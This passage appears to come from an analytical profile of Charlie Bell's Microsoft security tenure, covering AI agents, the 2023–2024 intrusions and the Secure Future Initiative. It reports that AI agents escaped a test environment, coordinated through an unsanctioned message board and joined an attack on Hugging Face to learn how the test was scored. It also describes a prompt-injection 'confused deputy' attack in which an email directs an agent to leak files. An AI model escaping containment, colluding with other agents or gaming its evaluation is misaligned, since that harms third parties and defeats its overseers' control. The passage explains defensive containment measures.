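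The product that followed most directly from this argument was Security Copilot, which uses generative AI to help security staff investigate and respond to attacks. In August 2025 Jakkal said that it had cut average incident response time by 30% and that more than 1,000 customers used it. That was perhaps one in 1,500 of Microsoft's nearly 1.5 million security customers at the time. Microsoft had also released 11 security agents that year, AI programs that carry out tasks with some independence. Outside companies had built five of them.

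### Agents as "double agents"

Bell had noticed a weakness in such agents by 2023. He told The CyberWire that because people instruct generative AI in ordinary language, anybody who can get words into the conversation may be able to manipulate it. He developed the point in *Beware of double agents*, an essay Microsoft published in November 2025. The essay starts from a forecast, in research sponsored by Microsoft, that 1.3 billion agents will be in use by 2028. Bell compared the good and bad possibilities to Star Trek's android officer Data and his evil twin, Lore.

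The main risk he described was what computer security specialists call the "confused deputy", in which an attacker who lacks access to something tricks a program that has it. For example, if a company lets an agent read incoming email and open internal files, an attacker could send a message telling it to forward a confidential file. The agent receives both this message and its owner's orders as text, and it may follow the wrong one. Ordinary software usually keeps commands and data further apart. Bell's other concern was "shadow agents", which staff run without approval or leave running after their owner has gone. Security teams cannot check the permissions of agents they do not know about.

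He proposed two kinds of control, borrowing the terms from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI:

- **Containment** means limiting what an agent can do. It should have only the access its task requires, and staff should monitor its actions and communications. If they cannot monitor an agent, the company should not run it.
- **Alignment**, as Bell used the word, means keeping an agent to its approved purpose. Companies should choose models trained to resist manipulation, and put protections in both the model and its instructions.

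He wanted every agent to have an identity, much as employees have badges, and a named human owner who would record what the agent is for. He also wanted companies to monitor what goes in and out of agents and keep them in approved environments. Most of this is standard security practice applied to a new kind of user. Alignment is the exception, because companies depend on models that developers cannot yet make fully resistant to manipulation, so containment has to work even when alignment fails.

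Microsoft also saw a market for products that put this advice into practice. In May 2025 it introduced Entra Agent ID, which gives agents identities. In January 2026 Nadella presented Agent 365, a system for managing and protecting agents, as part of "a major new category and significant growth opportunity".

### The evidence by 2026

Some evidence supports Bell's view that AI makes defenders faster. Nadella said in January 2026 that Icertis, a software company, had used Security Copilot agents to cut the time its staff spent sorting through alerts by 75%. But Icertis is a single customer that Microsoft chose to cite, and the figure measures time saved rather than attacks stopped.

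Microsoft's wider figures are less encouraging. They show no sign that attacks became harder as the company gathered more data, which is the change Bell expected. The number of signals it processed each day, meaning events that might help reveal an attack, rose from 24 trillion in early 2022 to 84 trillion in August 2025. In 2023 Bell said attackers took 77 minutes on average to reach their goal, and in *Microsoft at Deutsche Bank's 2025 Technology Conference* Jakkal put the time at 72 minutes or less. Password attacks rose from 579 a second in 2021 to 7,000. The two times may not measure quite the same thing, and none of these figures shows how many attacks failed.

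In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to want to learn how the test was scored.

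The incident supports Bell's insistence on containment, but it does not fit his main example, the confused deputy, which an outsider has to deceive. These agents were pursuing an aim of their own. Nadella concluded instead that companies should not depend on a single AI model, according to Fortune (2026). That advice suits Microsoft, which offers 11,000 models through Azure, but using several models does little to contain any one of them.

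AI can also find flaws in software before anyone attacks it. Defenders' data matters less here, because an attacker with a capable model and a copy of a program can look for flaws without knowing what is normal on other people's networks. Microsoft's own system, MDASH, found critical flaws in the parts of Windows that handle networking and authentication, according to Digital Watch's *Microsoft’s Cloud and AI strategy lifts revenue beyond expectations*. Engineers still have to write a fix for such flaws, and customers have to install it. By mid-2026, Microsoft was telling organisations on the *AI and agents* page of its security blog that they needed protection during "the gap between discovery and remediation".

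## Changing how Microsoft builds its own software, 2023–2026

Bell also wanted Microsoft's own software to become more secure, but most of the engineers who wrote it worked for other executives. About a year after he started, more than half a dozen current and former employees told The Information that he sometimes met resistance when he tried to make teams more vigilant about preventing and fixing flaws. One current manager said long-serving managers thought he was setting too high a bar for stopping attacks.

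Azure had suffered several embarrassing security failures in the previous year, so Bell had a good case for stricter security standards. But he had no way to make other executives' teams meet them until two intrusions and a government report gave him one.

### The intrusions and the Board's report

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into the Microsoft cloud email accounts of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. They took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone, according to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated major computer security incidents.

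The hackers had stolen a signing key. When someone signs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a piece of data that other services accept as proof of who the person is. The system signs the token with a secret key, so anyone with the key can forge tokens without knowing a password. The stolen key dated from 2016 and should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw let the hackers use it to open business and government email as well.

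Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, seven months before Bell started work. But it stopped replacing such keys by hand that year, after a large cloud outage, and did not finish building a system to replace them automatically. The key still worked 20 months after Bell arrived. By then Microsoft's identity group reported to him, so he shared responsibility for a failure that began before he joined.

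The State Department discovered the intrusion using a detailed log that Microsoft supplied only with a premium subscription. This gave a concrete example to critics who objected to Microsoft charging for security. In September 2023 Microsoft published an explanation of how the hackers had probably obtained the key. It soon found that it had no evidence for an important part of the explanation, but did not publish a correction until March 2024. When the Board finished its report, Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers had stolen the key.

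In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed a second intrusion, by hackers whom the US government links to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hackers read sensitive corporate email and reached some of Microsoft's source code and internal systems. They got in through an old test account protected only by a password, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft SFI progress report elicits cautious optimism*.

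In a report published in April 2024, the Board concluded that the 2023 intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate and requires an overhaul". One reason was that other large cloud companies already had protections that Microsoft lacked, which makes it hard to argue that the Board was judging with hindsight. It wanted Nadella and Microsoft's directors to publish a plan with dates and hold leaders to it. It also suggested delaying new features until security had improved substantially.

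### How the Secure Future Initiative works

Microsoft had begun to respond on 2 November 2023, while the Board was still investigating, by launching the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide programme to make its own software and systems more secure. Brad Smith's announcement, *A new world of security*, described three parts: AI-based defences, better software engineering, and stronger international rules to protect civilians from cyberattacks.

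Bell described the engineering work in an email to staff, which Microsoft (2023) published. Rajesh Jha, who ran the Experiences and Devices division, and Scott Guthrie also signed it, which gave it the authority of two executives whose engineers Bell did not manage. The three promised to automate more security checks during software development, replace signing keys automatically with no human access, and halve the time Microsoft took to deal with flaws in its cloud.

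Bell expanded the programme in May 2024, a month after the Board's report. In Microsoft's *Security above all else* (2024), he wrote that security would now come before all other features. Designers would have to consider it first, protections would be switched on without any effort by the customer, and Microsoft would keep improving its monitoring. The post divided the work into six areas:

- **Identities and secrets:** protect signing keys, passwords and the systems that check who is signing in.
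- **Tenants and production systems:** separate customers' and Microsoft's own cloud environments, called tenants, so that an intruder in one cannot move to another.
- **Networks:** record what is connected and divide networks into isolated sections.
- **Engineering systems:** protect source code and the tools that turn it into finished software.
- **Detection:** keep security logs for at least two years and look for unusual activity.
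- **Response:** fix serious flaws faster and tell customers more about them.

Many of the goals under these headings called for 100% coverage. A general instruction to be careful would not have achieved that in a company with more than 100,000 engineers, product managers and designers. Microsoft's *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024) describes a more mechanical procedure:

1. Microsoft writes a standard specific enough to check against particular code or equipment. One example is that employees must sign in by a method that resists phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into giving away their credentials.
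2. It makes an inventory of everything the standard covers and records which team owns each item.
3. New projects begin from templates that already meet the standard, and software monitors them so that they continue to meet it.
4. Teams receive tasks to correct older systems that fall short.
5. Managers follow progress on dashboards. Microsoft's senior leaders review the programme every week, and its directors receive a report every quarter.

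According to the September 2024 report, developers tend to work around security rules that slow them down. Microsoft therefore tries to make the approved method the easier one, for example by giving teams tools that already comply with the rules.

Bell's May 2024 post also describes weekly and monthly meetings where managers at all levels and senior engineers work through the details. These meetings resemble the weekly operations meeting at AWS, but there is no direct evidence that Bell brought the idea from there.

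### Deputies, pay and performance reviews

The programme also changed who was accountable for security. By September 2024, Microsoft had appointed 13 deputy chief information security officers. Some worked inside an engineering division, such as Azure or gaming, and reported to its management. Others covered a company-wide subject, such as identity, and reported to the chief information security officer, Igor Tsyganskiy, who had succeeded Bret Arsenault. Together they formed a council responsible for the company's overall security risk.

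A deputy inside Azure can see that a deadline is about to leave no time for security work and raise it with the people who set the deadline, but the deputy also works for those people. The council gives the deputies a second route, through Tsyganskiy, to the senior leaders and directors.

Microsoft tied part of its senior leaders' pay to security. From July 2024, a third of the individual performance part of each leader's bonus depended on a separate assessment by a committee of directors, according to GeekWire. Other employees had to include security in their performance reviews. In a memo quoted in Thurrott's *Microsoft Asks All of Its Employees to Prioritize Security*, Kathleen Hogan told them this was not "a check-the-box compliance exercise".

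These measures went beyond Bell's own powers. In *Prioritizing security above all else*, Nadella committed the whole company to the programme and told employees to "do security" if it conflicted with another priority. He said this could mean delaying new features or reducing support for old systems. The managers who had resisted Bell in 2022 now faced much the same demand from the chief executive, and their response would affect their reviews.

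Smith dealt with the political consequences. In written testimony to Congress in June 2024, he accepted Microsoft's responsibility for every issue the Board had raised (Smith, 2024, *Microsoft's work to strengthen cybersecurity protection*). Semafor (2024) reported that he also told Congress that Nadella had personally taken overall accountability for the company's security.

Bell directed the engineering programme and reported on it. CRN's *Microsoft Hires Ex-Google Cloud President Hayete Gallot As New Security Chief* lists overseeing the initiative among his main responsibilities, and TechRepublic says he and Nadella appointed the deputies. In the February 2026 memo, Nadella wrote that Bell "helped rally the company behind" the initiative. This is a more modest claim than saying he led it, and it fits a programme in which most of the engineers did not report to him.

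### The equivalent of 34,000 engineers

By September 2024, Microsoft said it had dedicated the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to the programme. This figure counts working time rather than people, so 100,000 people each spending about a third of their time on security tasks would produce much the same total. Bell's whole organisation had only 10,000 posts in 2022, so most of this effort must have come from outside it.

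In April 2025 Microsoft described the effort as equal to 34,000 engineers working for 11 months, or about 31,000 years of one engineer's work. On 10 November 2025 Microsoft's main progress post put the number of engineers at 35,000, while Microsoft's *Advancing security with Windows and Surface* (2025), published the same day, still gave 34,000. Microsoft does not explain in these reports how it decides which tasks count as security work, so the figure is best treated as a rough indication of scale.

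Microsoft also called this the largest cybersecurity engineering project in history. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* rejected the claim because Microsoft had not stopped developing its main products, as it had during its Trustworthy Computing campaign 22 years earlier. Microsoft could still be right if size is measured by the total amount of engineering work. But the objection is relevant to the Board's advice to put new features aside, because Microsoft was rapidly adding AI to its products at the time.

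### Measured results

Microsoft published four progress reports between September 2024 and July 2026. The second and third, both summarised in posts called *Securing our future*, came out in April and November 2025. CIO Dive names Bell as the author of the April post. The fourth, summarised in Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), came out five months after he left the security organisation, though much of the work it covers began under him.

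| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant sign-in for employees | 92% (April 2025) | 99.97% (July 2026) |
| Tokens for Microsoft's own applications checked by standard software | 73% (September 2024) | 90% (April 2025) |
| Unused applications removed | 730,000 (May 2024) | 1.4 million (July 2026) |
| Unused tenants removed | 5.75 million (September 2024) | 6.3 million (April 2025) |
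| Objectives complete or nearly complete | 5 of 28 (April 2025) | 6 (July 2026) |

Microsoft counted employee accounts in April 2025 and user-device pairs in July 2026, so the sign-in figures are not exactly comparable, but the improvement is still large. The figure was already 99.6% in November 2025, near the end of Bell's tenure.

Several changes deal directly with the causes of the two intrusions. By September 2024, Microsoft was keeping the main signing keys for its public and US government clouds in specialised hardware and replacing them automatically, so an old key should no longer remain valid for years because nobody retired it. Removing abandoned tenants also reduces the number of forgotten test accounts like the one the Russian hackers used. Microsoft never established how the Chinese hackers got the key, so it can say only that its new protections address the methods it suspects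 they used.

Progress on the full list of objectives was slower. In April 2025 Microsoft had nearly completed five and made significant progress on 11 more. Fifteen months later it had finished three, another three were nearly complete, and 12 were well advanced. If the total was still 28, ten were further behind. Microsoft had warned in 2024 that it might never reach 100% on many standards because the amount of work would keep changing.

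The promise to fix cloud flaws faster is harder to check. In April 2025 Microsoft reported that it met its shorter deadlines 73% of the time. By then the programme also covered more products and less serious flaws, which made the target harder to meet. The figure doesn't show whether Microsoft had halved the average time to fix a flaw, as Bell, Jha and Guthrie had promised.

Microsoft also reported that its engineers' sentiment about security had risen by nine points since early 2024. This is some evidence of a change in culture, the Board's main concern, but the survey may overstate the change because Microsoft ran it and now includes security in performance reviews.

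### What outsiders made of it

Early reactions were mostly favourable. Robert Joyce, a member of the Board, wrote soon after the Board's report that he had seen "significant effort" by Microsoft to improve its basic security (Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*). An editor at the security training organisation SANS (2024) wrote of the first progress report that Microsoft was "setting the standard". TechTarget described the reaction in a headline as "cautious optimism".

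Joyce's view deserves the most weight because he had helped investigate the failure and had little reason to flatter the company. But all these judgements date from 2024, when much of the work was unfinished. By September 2026, Microsoft's leaders were saying that the overhaul had produced results, according to *Accountability, oversight and AI* (Geller, 2026), an article on the news site Cybersecurity Dive. The leaders are well placed to know, but they also have an interest in reporting success.

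Attackers continued to exploit flaws in Microsoft's products. In July 2025 hackers broke into many organisations through SharePoint Server, document-sharing software that the organisations ran on their own machines. Microsoft acknowledged that an update earlier that month had only partly fixed the flaws, and linked some of the attackers to China. The initiative's published figures mostly concern Microsoft's own accounts, networks and cloud, so they could improve even if older SharePoint servers became no safer.

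The figures also measure how widely Microsoft has applied its protections, not how many attacks they have stopped. Wide coverage is useful, but leaving even a fraction of a per cent unprotected can matter, since the Russian hackers needed only one neglected account.

### From security chief to engineer

In February 2026 Nadella announced that Hayete Gallot would take over security and that Bell would work on engineering quality. Both would report to Nadella, who wrote that he and Bell had been planning the change "for some time", because Bell wanted to be an individual contributor. Bell kept the rank of executive vice president, according to his LinkedIn profile.

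Bell wrote that his LinkedIn title had been simply "engineer" for most of his time as an executive, and that he was excited to regain it along with "all the rights and privileges", GeekWire reported.

On this account, the change was a planned return to the work he liked. That fits the story he told in 2023, well before he had a job change to explain, about drifting into management at Oracle. But companies often describe a change of leader as long planned, and both men had reason to present this one kindly.

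Another possible explanation is that Microsoft needed a senior engineer to deal with outages and faulty updates. Nadella mentions neither in his memo, but he calls quality one of the company's core priorities. The two explanations could both be true, since Bell may have wanted to return to engineering when Nadella had an engineering problem for him. There is no good evidence that Nadella removed him because of the security failures, and the worst of those had become public two years earlier.

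As an individual contributor, Bell had no organisation to command, so the label "quality czar", used in some press accounts, is misleading. The Quality Excellence Initiative, Microsoft's programme for engineering quality, was also under way before he joined it. According to the memo, it had already increased accountability and sped up progress towards engineering goals. Bell would work on it with Guthrie and Mala Anand, another Microsoft executive.

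Reporting to Nadella gives Bell access to the person who can settle disputes between divisions, but he still has to persuade other executives' teams to change how they work, much as he did in 2022. Neither the memo nor Microsoft's statement to CRN sets a target for the job, and there is little public information about what he had done in it by December 2026.

### Events since the change

By July 2026 Gallot had replaced top executives and was combining engineering teams in the organisation Bell had built, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft’s New Security Chief Replaces Top Execs to Force an AI Overhaul* (2026). The business was developing more AI security products and cutting back some of its more traditional work. New leaders often choose new deputies, so these changes are weak evidence that anything was wrong with Bell's arrangements. Results from the second half of 2026 onwards increasingly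 reflect Gallot's decisions.

Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), a post on the Secure Future Initiative's July progress report, describes an AI system that examines a cloud service's code, identity settings and network together to find weaknesses that an attacker could combine. Microsoft's engineers confirmed more than 90% of its findings. The post also shows that some basic work remained. Microsoft had stopped 83% of its pipelines, the automated systems that build its software, from fetching outside code from unapproved sources, but the other 17% could presumably still do so.

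Quality also remained a problem. In November 2026 Microsoft had a 20-hour outage that began with a fix it had shipped months earlier, according to *Microsoft’s outage started with a fix* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Testing had not caught the bug. No available account connects Bell with the fix or the recovery.

This kind of fault is especially hard to prevent because it appears months after the change that caused it. AWS teams released changes in stages and reversed them when an alarm went off, which works well if a fault appears quickly but protects much less against one that stays hidden until long after the release. Outages can also damage security. The 2021 outage led Microsoft to stop replacing its signing keys.
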